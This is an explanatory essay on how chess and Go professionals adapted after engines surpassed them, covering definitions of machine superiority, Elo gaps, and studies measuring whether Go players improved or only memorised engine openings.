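# How expert communities changed after machines surpassed them

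## What it means for machines to surpass a field

Since the 1990s, computer programs have surpassed the best human players of one board game after another. A program beat the world chess champion in 1997, and another beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in 2016. Professional chess and Go continued, with tournaments, titles and coaches. Players of both games write down their moves, leaving a kind of record that hardly any other occupation has, so researchers can compare how people played before and after programs surpassed them.

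Outside games, programs now match or beat experts in parts of medicine, science and mathematics. Some researchers fear "gradual disempowerment", in which humans lose influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI rather than a sudden takeover. In *When machines take over*, the sociologist Fabian Anicker (2025) proposes professional chess as a model case for such changes. He argues that chess is useful because the change there went deep, began early and left visible traces, though he does not think it is typical. How much of what happened in chess applies to other fields depends partly on what people mean by a machine being "better" than the experts, and they use the word for situations that have little in common.

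### Surpassed, solved, replaced

Machines have surpassed a field when the best machine reliably does the field's core task better than the best human. The machine can still make mistakes, as long as the best humans make more of them or worse ones.

Solving a game is much harder. It means establishing how the game ends when neither side makes a mistake. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) distinguish three levels of solution. For an ultra-weakly solved game, researchers know the result of perfect play but have no strategy for achieving it. For a weakly solved game, they also have a strategy that secures that result from the opening position. For a strongly solved game, they know the result of perfect play from every position that could arise. Checkers is weakly solved. Perfect play ends in a draw, and Schaeffer's program has a strategy that guarantees at least a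 draw with either colour.

The team worked from both ends of the game. Its computers started with positions that have one piece on the board, then two, then three, until they had determined the outcome of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until every line that mattered reached a position in that database, which happens fairly soon because the rules force players to capture. The work ran from 1989 to 2007, with a break of about five years. Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions, but the proof needed fewer than one in a million of them, because the team could show that the rest had no bearing on the result. Science News incorrectly reported that the program had examined every possible position.

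Nobody has worked out perfect play for chess or Go. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of positions in chess between 10^40 and 10^50, and checkers has roughly the square root of that number. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) gives 10^170 for Go. Engines, which are programs that play a game or evaluate positions in it, are also still far from perfect. Stockfish is a free engine that has led computer chess for years. Its developers reported that version 19, released in September 2026, won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 18. Version 18 was therefore not playing perfect chess, even though no human could hope to beat it.

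An engine's evaluation of a move is therefore the best estimate available, and the next release may revise it. Studies that grade human moves against an engine's are using a standard that can change. Anicker also thinks players were lucky that engines have not solved the game. If engines had found a forced win or draw that people could easily memorise, the game might not have survived.

Machines have replaced people in a field when people no longer do the work, whether or not the machines do it better. Automated telephone menus, for example, replaced receptionists without being better at the job. Chess engines have not replaced human players, even though they play better than anyone, and people still compete in the world championship. Anicker attributes this to spectators caring about the effort and mistakes of human competitors. That would not be a reason to keep a radiologist who was less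 accurate than a machine.

### When it happened

| Year | Game | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Backgammon | Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beats the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 |
| Early 1990s | Backgammon | Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, trained on games against itself, comes close to the best players |
| 1994–1996 | Checkers | Chinook takes the world title in 1994 and by 1996 is far stronger than any human |
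| 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |
| 2007 | Checkers | Schaeffer's group solves the game |
| 2016 | Go | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| From 2017 | Go | Superhuman programs reach the public |
| By 2017 | Shogi | The strongest programs have beaten human champions |
| 2017 | Poker | Libratus beats four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em |

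Most of these entries are single events, and one victory is not enough to show that a machine reliably surpasses experts. The clearest example is the 1979 backgammon match, which Berliner's program won with favourable dice, although later analysis found that Villa had made fewer mistakes. In checkers, Marion Tinsley, who lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, narrowly beat Chinook in 1992 and withdrew from the 1994 rematch because he was ill. He died eight months later, so their matches never settled which was stronger. The evidence for Chinook's superiority came afterwards. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, the program took less than a second to refute a judgement that checkers masters had held about one position for 97 years.

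The year 1997 is only an approximate date for when machines surpassed people at chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) record in *Deep Blue* that Kasparov beat an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in 1996, then lost to an improved one in 1997 by a single point over six games. The 1997 match could easily have gone the other way. The date is still a fair starting point because chess programs kept improving for the next two decades, while people had no comparable way to improve as fast. Machines took longer to surpass people at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, partly because captured pieces change sides and return to the board. In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues wrote in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that programs had "only recently" defeated shogi's human champions.

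Other professionals could not take home and study the Go machine that defeated Lee, who retired three years after the match. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes public programs of superhuman strength as widely available in the years after the match. Any effect on how professionals train should therefore appear from about 2017 onwards, rather than from the match itself.

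Even a program that has surpassed every human player can have a weakness that people can exploit. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a leading public Go program, in 14 games out of 15, using a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to attack KataGo. KataGo remained far stronger than any professional against ordinary good play, so Go still counts as surpassed.

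### How an engine judges a position

A chess or Go program usually cannot calculate to the end of the game, so it has to put a value on the position where it stops. Programs differ in where that value comes from.

In the older kind of machine, people wrote the rules. Deep Blue scored a position by combining more than 8,000 weighted features, including the safety of the king, the arrangement of the pawns and trapped pieces. It averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov, and it skipped any line of play once it had shown that one side would never allow it. After Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, Campbell and colleagues judged the search good enough and spent most of their time on the scoring, adding features to address weaknesses found in the Kasparov games and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

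An engine of this kind contains only as much understanding of chess as its makers can put into words. Anicker uses this to make sense of Kasparov's unproven accusation that a human had secretly helped Deep Blue. The accusation was at least plausible in 1997, because human judgement would have made the machine stronger.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, Go is so subtle that no scientist could find rules of thumb that worked for it. AlphaGo instead learned from records of expert games, and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. Its successors, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, learned without human games.

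AlphaZero starts with the rules and at first plays at random. A neural network (in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers) takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 and +1. The program uses both to guide its search as it plays a game against itself. The actual result, z, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, (z − v)², and to bring its move probabilities closer to the moves that the search favoured. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the process repeats.

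After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than the Stockfish of the day, which still relied on hand-written rules. Those four hours involved a lot of computation, since DeepMind had 5,000 specialised chips generating games. The fully trained program then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better which positions to examine.

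The two designs have since merged. Stockfish still searches much as the older engines did, but its developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in version 16.1. They now train its network on positions scored with a network from Leela, a public engine modelled on AlphaZero.

Engines can convert forecasts like v into a win rate, an estimate from 0 to 100 percent of a player's chance of winning from a position. In Go, where draws are rare, a forecast of 0 means 50 percent and a forecast of +0.2 means 60 percent. In chess, a forecast of the expected result also counts each draw as half a win, so 60 percent could mean 60 wins and 40 losses in 100 games, or 20 wins and 80 draws.

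Two features of the number affect all research that uses it. First, it estimates the chance of winning if both sides keep playing like the engine, so a tired human can still lose from 90 percent. Second, it ignores the margin of victory. In Go, a half-point win counts the same as a fifty-point win, so a move that gives away territory without endangering the win barely lowers the number.

### How large the gap is

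Players' strength has its own scale, the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A single rating means nothing by itself; the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Equal ratings give 0.5. A player rated 200 points below the opponent should score about 0.24.

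Anicker cites 2882, reached by Magnus Carlsen, as the highest human chess rating, and 3642 as the estimated rating of Stockfish in April 2025. Under the Elo formula, this 760-point gap gives Carlsen at his peak an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(760/400)), or about 0.012 per game. Over 100 games he would score about 1.2 points, most likely from two or three draws. Stockfish's rating on the same list was about 3650 by November 2026, which barely changes the prediction.

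The sum is only an illustration, because the two ratings come from different pools. Carlsen earned his against people, while Stockfish earns its rating against other engines, and a rating has meaning only relative to the opponents it was earned against. Adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not affect predictions about games between engines, but it would change every comparison with humans. Engine ratings can also vary widely between lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 4093 on the list for one chess variant with shuffled pieces and at 3829 on the list for another, which the testers had recently restarted. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws also compress rating differences in top-level chess.

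Thinking time is another way to describe the gap. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds if the champion had two hours for the game. Nobody has played this match, but the estimate also suggests a large gap, and it does not depend on combining two rating pools.

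### Two thresholds

A machine crosses the champion threshold when it beats a field's best human. It crosses a later one, the contribution threshold, when humans can no longer improve its work, and this may matter more to experts. Between the two thresholds, a chess grandmaster who loses to an engine can still correct it, and a human-machine team can do better than the machine alone. After the contribution threshold, the grandmaster's corrections make the play worse.

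In chess, the thresholds were about twenty years apart. Anicker attributes this to a weakness in the hand-written engines, which calculated superbly but played less well in quiet positions that required long-term planning, where human intuition could still help. Self-taught engines removed that weakness. He quotes the grandmaster Vincent Keymer, then among the world's top twenty, as saying that "engines cannot be corrected anymore by human players". In 2024, a former challenger for the world title recalled that ten years earlier, with a laptop and their own knowledge, they would not have feared a supercomputer. They now doubted that a human partner would add anything to a supercomputer.

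This is testimony from people well placed to know, not a controlled test. Such a test would pit an engine against the same engine assisted by a grandmaster. The closest example is from August 2014, when Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish with the help of an older engine and lost 1.5–0.5. His engine was weaker than Stockfish, so we can't separate his contribution from the engine's weakness. Anicker is also inconsistent about when humans stopped being useful. He writes that by 2017 human intervention could only make engines play worse, but elsewhere that humans kept a useful role until the self-taught engines arrived. The late 2010s is about as exact a date as the evidence allows.

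Go professionals seem to have had almost no such interval. By October 2017, AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games, was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee nineteen months earlier.

Both thresholds are harder to locate outside games, because a job is seldom one task. A radiologist reads scans, but also advises on which scan to order, performs biopsies and talks to the surgeon. A program might pass the contribution threshold on one type of scan and be useless for the rest of the job. Many occupations also lack anything like an Elo rating. Anicker contrasts chess and stock trading, where results show who is better, with journalism and software development, where people can dispute the standard itself. Anyone who claims that machines have surpassed doctors or programmers therefore needs to specify the task, the measure and which experts the machines are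 compared with.

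## Whether Go professionals got better or only memorised

Go professionals have been able to study with superhuman programs since 2017, and the researchers who have measured their moves conclude that they improved. "Improved" can mean three things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. It can mean that professionals make better moves, as measured by a reliable standard such as an engine's evaluation. It can mean that they understand the game better, so that they can find good moves in positions unlike any they have studied. It can also mean that they would beat earlier players, for example that the professionals of 2026 would win a long match against those of 2015.

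Elo ratings can't show whether today's Go professionals are better than earlier ones, because the ratings are relative. If every professional improved by the same amount overnight, no rating would change. Ratings do change when some players improve more than others, but today's professionals can't play those of 2015 as they were then, so researchers have mostly measured moves instead.

### Scoring moves with an engine

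Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, the engine KataGo picked the move it would have made in the same position. It then estimated the player's win rate after its own move and after the human's, simulating 10,000 continuations per decision. The researchers turned the difference into a score, the Decision Quality Index (DQI):

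DQI = 100 − (win rate after the engine's best move − win rate after the move played)

If the engine's best move would leave a player with a 55 percent chance of winning, and the player chooses a move that leaves 52 percent, the chosen move scores 97, which is 100 minus the difference of 3 percentage points. The engine's move scores 100 even in a losing position, because the index measures only the difference in winning chances between the chosen move and the best one.

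Average scores could drift simply because different people were playing, so the researchers separated the player from the year. In simplified form, their model is

quality of player i in year t = aᵢ + yₜ + error

where aᵢ is the player's usual level and yₜ is whatever that year added for everyone. From 1950 to 2016 the year effect hardly moved, apart from a slight rise and fall in the first ten moves during the 1980s. Then it climbed steeply. Moves made after the arrival of superhuman engines scored about 0.6 points higher than earlier ones, and the gain was larger for moves that broke with all recorded games.

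Shin and colleagues had not expected the year effects to stay flat for 66 years, but the professionals of 2015 may still have been much better than those of 1950. Because every player has a separate aᵢ, the year effects track how the same people's play changed from one year to another. If each generation had entered the profession slightly stronger than the last and then stayed at that level, the player terms would include all the progress and the year effects would still be flat. For the same reason, strong newcomers replacing weak veterans cannot explain the rise after 2016, because it reflects better moves by people who were already professionals.

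Many people in AI now consider it settled that Go professionals got better. The computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu said in Scientific American that these findings and related work show that "clearly, AI can help improve human decision-making". Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that he was delighted to learn human players had improved because of superhuman AI's creative moves.

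### Who gained most, and when in the game

*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, *Strategic Management Journal*, 2025) covered a shorter period in more detail. The researchers used Leela Zero, a public engine built on the design of AlphaGo Zero, to score 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 games played between 2015 and 2019. Before February 2017, when the first superhuman program became public, the average move lowered the player's win rate by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points, or 30.5 percent, smaller. Moves that lowered the win rate by ten points or more became about a third less common, and the worst mistake in a player's opening shrank by 22 percent. Two groups of researchers, using different engines and periods, therefore found gains of roughly the same size.

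The gains were largest at the start of the game and shrank as Choi and colleagues added later moves to the average. They give figures for this by comparing players who were under 27 in February 2017 with older ones. Over the first 30 moves, the younger group improved by 0.203 points a move more than the older group. Over the first 180 moves, the difference was only 0.050. That second average still contains the 30 opening moves, so the later play contributed even less than it suggests. If every game lasted at least 180 moves, the younger players' extra gain from move 31 onwards was

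(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02 points a move

or about a tenth of their extra gain in the opening.

Younger professionals improved more than older ones. Choi and colleagues divided the players into three age groups and found that the youngest third gained 0.338 points more than the oldest third, and the middle third gained 0.248 more. They think that younger professionals trusted the programs more and found them easier to use. Young players may also learn any new material faster. Players at every skill level improved, the weakest slightly more than the strongest. The bottom fifth cut its losses by up to 49.3 percent and the top tenth by up to 44.8 percent.

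The age comparison also offers the only direct evidence about results. Younger players won 53.1 percent of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5 percent from 2017 to 2019. Part of that increase would probably have happened anyway, since the younger group was approaching its best years while the older group aged. After adjusting for ranking and for the individual players, Choi and colleagues estimated the younger players' extra chance of winning at 2.4 percentage points. Better opening moves accounted for only 19 percent of that. Most of the extra wins came from something else, possibly better play later in the game, which the opening data don't cover.

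The working-paper version of the study, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), compares Chinese and South Korean professionals with Japanese ones. AlphaGo played its famous matches in South Korea and China, and people there searched for it online about twenty times as much as people in Japan did. Before 2017, the two groups played openings of about the same quality. Afterwards, the Chinese and South Korean professionals improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points a move more than the Japanese did. An expert the researchers interviewed attributed Japan's slower adoption of AI partly to its view of Go as an art form.

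### Comparisons without a control group

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean control group, because every professional could download the new programs. A before-and-after comparison like theirs can show when and how much play changed, but not why, because the measured change would include the effects of anything else that happened in professional Go around 2017.

But it is hard to imagine another cause that fits the details. Opening quality rose by 0.007 points a quarter before February 2017 and by about 0.12 points a quarter afterwards. Another cause would have had to begin at the same time, affect the young more than the old, and affect players in Seoul and Beijing more than those in Tokyo. It would also have had to lead players to choose the engine's top-ranked move more often. The researchers found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program far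 weaker than professionals, so extra practice against a computer was not enough by itself.

South Korean conscription provides something closer to a control group. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, again by how much each move reduced the player's win rate. Korean men must spend 18 to 24 months in the armed forces before they turn 29. Conscripted professionals could play in a tournament once a month at most, and they lacked the time and hardware to study with an engine. Their moves did not improve. After October 2017, players who were free to study reduced their average loss per move by 0.278 points more than the conscripts did. Military service itself does not seem to have harmed move quality, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, made moves about as good as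 everyone else's.

Conscripts also lost touch with their colleagues, so they may have missed the new openings however these spread. But the new openings originally came from engines. Together with the evidence on timing, age and country, the comparison makes it very likely that engines caused the improvement in opening moves. It doesn't show what players with access to engines learned.

Shin, Kim and Kim also infer from the timing of the improvement that people learn from an AI's "reasoning process" rather than from its actions. Play barely changed in the nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it improved after Leela Zero became public in October 2017. Professionals could see AlphaGo's moves but not the analysis behind them. With Leela Zero on their own computers, they could see the candidate moves, the win rate of each and the predicted continuation. They could also try a move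 of their own and see which replies exposed its weaknesses.

Professionals may have improved because Leela Zero let them see the engine's calculations, but it also gave them the engine's moves for any position they entered. Before that, they had only the limited number of AlphaGo games that DeepMind had released. The public engine would have been as useful to a professional who wanted to memorise good moves as to one who wanted to understand them.

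### The memorisation objection

All 5.8 million moves in the 2023 study come from the first 60 moves of a game, though a full game lasts about 240. Shin and colleagues explain in a footnote that they stopped there because, based on earlier work with Korean professionals, human learning from AI seemed to be concentrated in those moves. In that earlier work, players gave away less win rate after 2017 in moves 1 to 50, but about as much as before in moves 51 to 140. Looking only at the part of the game where play has improved is a reasonable way to study how it improved, but it can't show that professionals became better at Go as a whole.

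The opening is also the part of the game in which memory helps most. Professionals learn joseki, standard sequences of moves for one corner of the board, which players regard as fair to both sides. Replacing their old joseki with the engine's would raise their opening scores even if they didn't understand why the new moves were better. Choi and colleagues take the growing match between human moves and the engine's first choice as a sign of genuine learning. Players can't consult engines during professional games, so they must have learned something beforehand, but memorising the engine's moves would also increase the match.

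Shin and colleagues tested for this. If players had only memorised, they reasoned, the gains should disappear wherever memory runs out.

The researchers first removed every move that matched the engine's top choice, about 40 percent of the total, and found that the remaining moves had still improved. They then compared games in blocks of ten moves and found that quality had also risen in moves 21 to 50. Players could hardly have memorised the best replies at that stage, because by move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that appeared in no earlier game. The researchers had planned to look as far as move 60 but report the gain only up to move 50, which fits the earlier finding that it stops at about that point. Finally, they found that players also replied better when an opponent first departed from the engine's preferred line. They concluded that memorisation "cannot be the sole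 explanation".

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player and Go teacher argues that Go players can still draw on memory when the board position as a whole is new. Chess pieces act across the whole board, so players memorise whole positions and can't rely on memory in a new one. Go players begin in the corners and along the sides, where stones in one area have little effect on stones in another, so they memorise one corner at a time. A board that nobody has seen before can therefore be made up of four familiar corners.

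The teacher describes a practice game that had reached move 36. From move 7 on, it matched no game in a database of 80,000, yet both players had played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. The teacher says that a player in a typical tournament game makes at most five to ten real decisions before move 60.

This is a strong reply to the test on moves 21 to 50, which assumes that a new board means a new problem. The teacher answers the other tests by saying that the early board usually offers more than ten almost equally good moves, and that strong players know most of them and have learned how to answer them. A player may have learned a move from the engine even if it differs from the engine's first choice, and an opponent who departs from the best line has often switched to another well-known one.

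Shin and colleagues illustrate their last test with an example that supports the teacher. In the example, the first four stones go to the matching points in the four corners. The third stone is not the engine's choice, so the researchers would examine the fourth as a response to an unexpected move. But the fourth stone takes the last empty corner, which professionals have done in many games.

Memorisation alone can also raise the score on the test that removes the engine's top choices. For example, a player might make ten opening moves, of which four match the engine, three are slightly inferior and lose 0.5 points each, and three are bad and lose 5 points each. Without the four matching moves, the average loss is 2.75 points, a DQI of 97.25. If the player then memorises the engine's move for two of the bad cases and changes nothing else, six moves match. The remaining four are the three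 slight errors and one bad move, with an average loss of about 1.6 points and a DQI of 98.4. The real data may not work like this, but the test can't distinguish this effect from an improvement in the player's own moves.

None of this proves that players only memorised. Professionals still have to choose which joseki suits the stones elsewhere on the board, and they may have learned from engines to choose better. The estimate of five to ten decisions comes from one player's experience, and nobody has counted them in professional games. Remembering and understanding also overlap. Someone who has tried twenty wrong replies to a corner sequence and seen an engine refute each one has memorised many moves, but probably also knows why the right reply works.

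Professionals memorised joseki (standard corner sequences) long before AlphaGo, often by copying whichever master was winning at the time. Since 2017 they have been able to copy AI programs, which are stronger players. Copying is enough to explain why their opening moves have improved, and the tests don't show whether they also understand the game better.

### What a percentage point is worth

The teacher also objects to the measure. White moves second and receives compensation points, called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. On an empty board, the teacher's computer gives White a 60 percent win rate with a komi of 7.5 and 44 percent with 6.5. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 percentage points of win rate at the start of the game, so a small slip in the opening can score as low as 84 on the Decision Quality Index.

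Later in the game, the same mistake may barely lower the score. A player whose win rate has fallen to 10 percent can lose at most 10 more points, so no move in that position can score below 90. Even a small further drop takes a much larger blunder. The teacher accepts the index for comparing moves at the same stage of the game, which is how Shin and colleagues mostly use it. Comparing an opening move with one from the middle of the game is misleading, because an 8-point error means something different in each.

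Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so an opening improvement of 0.756 percentage points a move adds up to about 11 percentage points. Based on the komi figures, that is worth roughly 0.7 of a point of territory. If the opponent has improved as well, most of that advantage cancels out.

Professionals lose far more in the rest of the game. In the first 150 moves, Shin, Kim and Kim found an average loss of 3.43 percentage points a move for the eventual winner and 3.88 for the loser. Over 75 moves each, that comes to about 260 points for the winner and 290 for the loser. The samples differ and the sum is crude, but a Go player might be unimpressed by 11 points because a human who leaves the opening slightly ahead has many chances to lose that lead.

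The teacher's point about measurement also weakens the teacher's own conclusion that play after move 60 has not improved at all. If the index becomes less sensitive as games are decided, win-rate loss in the later stages could stay the same even if players had improved. The index would not miss all of that improvement, because many games are still close at move 100, and the losses that Shin, Kim and Kim recorded were largest in the middle of the game.

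### Play after the opening

The claim that nothing improved after the opening rests mainly on one set of curves, drawn from Korean games played up to March 2020, less than two and a half years after Leela Zero appeared. Shin, Kim and Kim themselves wondered whether professionals had tried to improve their middle game and failed because its positions are too complex and varied to yield general lessons.

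Even players who are learning properly might be expected to improve first in the opening. Choi and colleagues point out in their working paper that a professional who plays 100 games against an engine will see much the same first thirty moves 100 times. After that the games diverge, and the player meets each later position only once. A commenter on *how go players disempower themselves to ai*, an essay about engines and Go culture, similarly suggests that engines may have produced the most usable knowledge about the first 60 moves. The early gains would then reflect where engines teach best, and the middle game would improve more slowly. If players are only memorising, however, their middle game should hardly improve at all, and by 2026 there should be some evidence of which is true.

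The newest data show that the middle game has changed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "strategic tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026, meaning how much the outcome in one part of the board depends on the others. The researchers used KataGo, which estimates which side will end up owning each point. They added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how the expected ownership of every group of stones and every disputed area shifted, and repeated this many times. Groups and areas whose expected ownership shifted together received a strong link, especially if they were close to each other. The tension of the position is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links, which grows when many strong links connect. Players can treat each fight separately when tension is low, but a single move can affect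 several fights at once when it is high.

Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Professionals after 2016 left more of the board unresolved than their predecessors had, including in the middle game, when tension peaks and memorised corner sequences are long over. The rise began eight years before AlphaGo, so superhuman engines can't have started it. Cerioli and colleagues link its start to earlier programs like Crazy Stone, but those were much weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no effect of Crazy Stone on opening moves.

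More tension doesn't mean more skill. Among human players it falls as rank rises, because beginners get into messy local fights that experts avoid, and for most of the game random moves produce more of it than any real player does. Cerioli and colleagues distinguish modern professionals' tension from beginners' by the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured, and on those measures professionals are close to engines. In positions where either side could still win, human error rates climbed steadily through the late middle game, while engines' error rates stayed low. The researchers conclude that professionals have learned to play in more complex positions but still handle them less well than engines do.

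Harder positions complicate the evidence on both sides. If professionals in 2015 and 2019 both gave away 4 percentage points a move in the middle game, but the 2019 positions were harder, the later players would be more skilful even though a graph of move quality would show no change. They might equally have copied the engine in choosing complicated positions without having its ability to play them, in which case the harder positions would simply be a new source of mistakes. Cerioli and colleagues compared human errors with engine errors, but choosing between these explanations would require comparing professionals' errors before and after 2017 in positions of equal difficulty.

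That comparison is possible with existing records. KataGo already estimates the ownership of every point, so researchers could score whole games up to 2026 by the territory each move gives away. They could match positions from the two periods by tension or by how often strong players go wrong in them. They could also define a new position by its local pattern rather than the whole board, to suit the way Go players learn. They would then look for moments when the local pattern was absent from both human games and common engine lines, and check whether the moves there had improved.

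Records will never show exactly what a player had studied, so the cleanest test of understanding would be an experiment. Professionals would solve unfamiliar middle-game problems without help, be randomly assigned to study for some months with an engine or from human games, and then solve new problems. Researchers have tried something similar in chess, teaching grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero. To track future progress, professionals could also play regular handicap games against one unchanging version of an engine. Their scores would rise only if they became stronger, and the gain would be visible even if all their rivals improved at the same rate.

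One participant in the discussion of *how go players disempower themselves to ai* sees no improvement after move 60, but says they would change their mind if there were evidence that players understand the engine's moves well enough to keep up the higher standard after leaving its lines. The teacher who criticised the 2023 study knows individuals who have plainly learned from engines, and is trying to work out what separates them from the rest.

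## How chess preparation and skill changed

Chess players have trained with computers since the late 1970s, so any benefit has had much longer to spread beyond the opening than in Go. It is also easier in chess to tell when players stop relying on memory, because one unfamiliar move can make a memorised sequence useless.

### Preparing with an engine

A grandmaster preparing to play Black against a known opponent looks up the opponent's games in a database to see which openings to expect. They enter the likely positions into an engine, which lists the best moves with an evaluation of each. They look for a move that scores almost as well as the best one but that few people have played. Ideally, the natural reply to it is a mistake. They then find an answer to each reply the opponent might make and continue down every branch that seems likely. Anicker notes that players may discard lines that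 don't suit their style or are too complicated for a human. The grandmaster memorises the rest and goes over it again before the game.

Memorising opening lines is hard because they multiply. If the opponent has three sensible replies at each turn, five turns produce 3^5, or 243, lines. Players reduce the number by guessing what the opponent will do, so anyone who always plays the same opening is easy to prepare for. Anicker mentions a French grandmaster who was surprised 18 moves into his favourite opening by a piece sacrifice his opponent had prepared with a computer. According to TechSpot, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both sides know to be equal, and top players draw more games than they used to.

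### When the memorised moves run out

A prepared line can end in a position that an engine evaluates as equal only because Black has one good plan, which a human may not find. The player has reached it from memory and may not know what the moves were for.

Anicker reports that players often make mistakes soon after the opponent departs from the engine's line. The departure is usually an inferior move, but to benefit from it the prepared player has to work out why it is inferior, which the engine's numerical evaluation doesn't explain. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called the disconnect between players' computer preparation and their own understanding "terrible", because the computer is "far, far too strong for you". Anicker relies on testimony like this rather than on a count of errors. Clock times could help produce a count by showing where preparation ends, since players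 make memorised moves in seconds and then slow down.

Some grandmasters with exceptional memories respond by preparing even more deeply. Others play a slightly inferior move early on so that the opponent can't rely on engine preparation. An engine might rate White's advantage from moving first at a third of a pawn, so White can give up half of that and still be no worse than level. This works best for the stronger player, who can expect to outplay the opponent from a level position. It becomes less effective with repeated use, because the next opponent can find the move in a database and prepare for it.

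### Whether the best players became more accurate

In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) used Stockfish 16 to grade more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. For each year they took the world's twenty highest-rated players, the top twenty under 20 and the top twenty over 65. They analysed all these players' games at normal time limits, including the opponents' moves. Their main measure was accuracy, or how closely a player's moves keep to the engine's preferred ones. They left out the first ten moves, which players at this level tend to know already, and everything after move 60. Their data therefore include the middle of the game, most of which the largest Go study left out.

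The top twenty players performed at about the same level from 1985 until the mid-to-late 1990s. They then improved until the early 2010s, levelled off, and became less accurate in 2020 and 2021. The under-20s improved suddenly around 1999. The over-65s seem to have improved from the mid-2010s, but they played so few games in earlier years that the change may only reflect better data. The members of each group change from year to year, so these figures measure the group's standard of play rather than the progress of individuals.

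Bilalić and colleagues say their evidence that computers caused the improvement of the 1990s is largely circumstantial. The internet and large databases of games reached players at about the same time as strong engines. Accuracy among the top twenty correlated strongly with the strength of the best engine available to them (r = 0.75), but two things that rise for decades will correlate even if neither affects the other.

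The improvement was also small. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the share of moves by the top twenty players that matched the engine's first choice rose by about 2 percentage points. An earlier study by Strittmatter and colleagues found a rise of more than 8 points, but it covered only world champions and their opponents.

Memory could account for a rise of 2 percentage points, because leaving out ten moves doesn't remove all the preparation. Suppose a game lasts 40 moves, so the study grades 30 per player, and a player who has to think finds the engine's first choice half the time. Memorising one more engine move then raises the share of matching moves by 0.5/30, or 1.7 percentage points, so remembering one or two extra moves per game would produce the whole improvement. The data on errors also fit this explanation. As engines became stronger, the top twenty made fewer small errors, but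 their rate of blunders (errors worth two pawns or more) had no statistically significant relationship with engine strength.

### Two readings of the same study

Later papers describe these results differently. Beheim stresses the rise in skill among young players and steady improvement since then, while Anicker writes that elite players have become less precise in the past few years. Both descriptions have some support in the study because Bilalić and colleagues fitted two kinds of curve. One could bend in any direction and shows the rise, the plateau and the fall. The other allowed for a sudden jump followed by a straight line. For the under-20s, it shows a jump around 1999 and an upward slope afterwards, but it couldn't show a fall at the end of that slope because the line had to be straight.

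Beheim's reading fits the results up to the early 2010s. After that, the flexible curves show no further improvement among either the top twenty or the under-20s. The data do show the recent fall that Anicker describes, but the evidence for it comes mainly from two years, and when the researchers tested for abrupt changes, they did not find a significant break there.

Anicker suggests that accuracy fell because players were avoiding the engine's lines. An inferior move after move ten would lower a player's accuracy directly, and an earlier one could lead to unfamiliar positions in which both players make more mistakes. But this doesn't explain why the drop came in 2020. Anicker also says that the researchers found the drop inexplicable, but they offer two possible causes, faster time limits and playing from home during the pandemic. They doubt that playing from home could have had such a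 large effect. Games from 2022 onwards would help show whether the pandemic caused the drop, because if it did, accuracy should have recovered once normal tournaments resumed.

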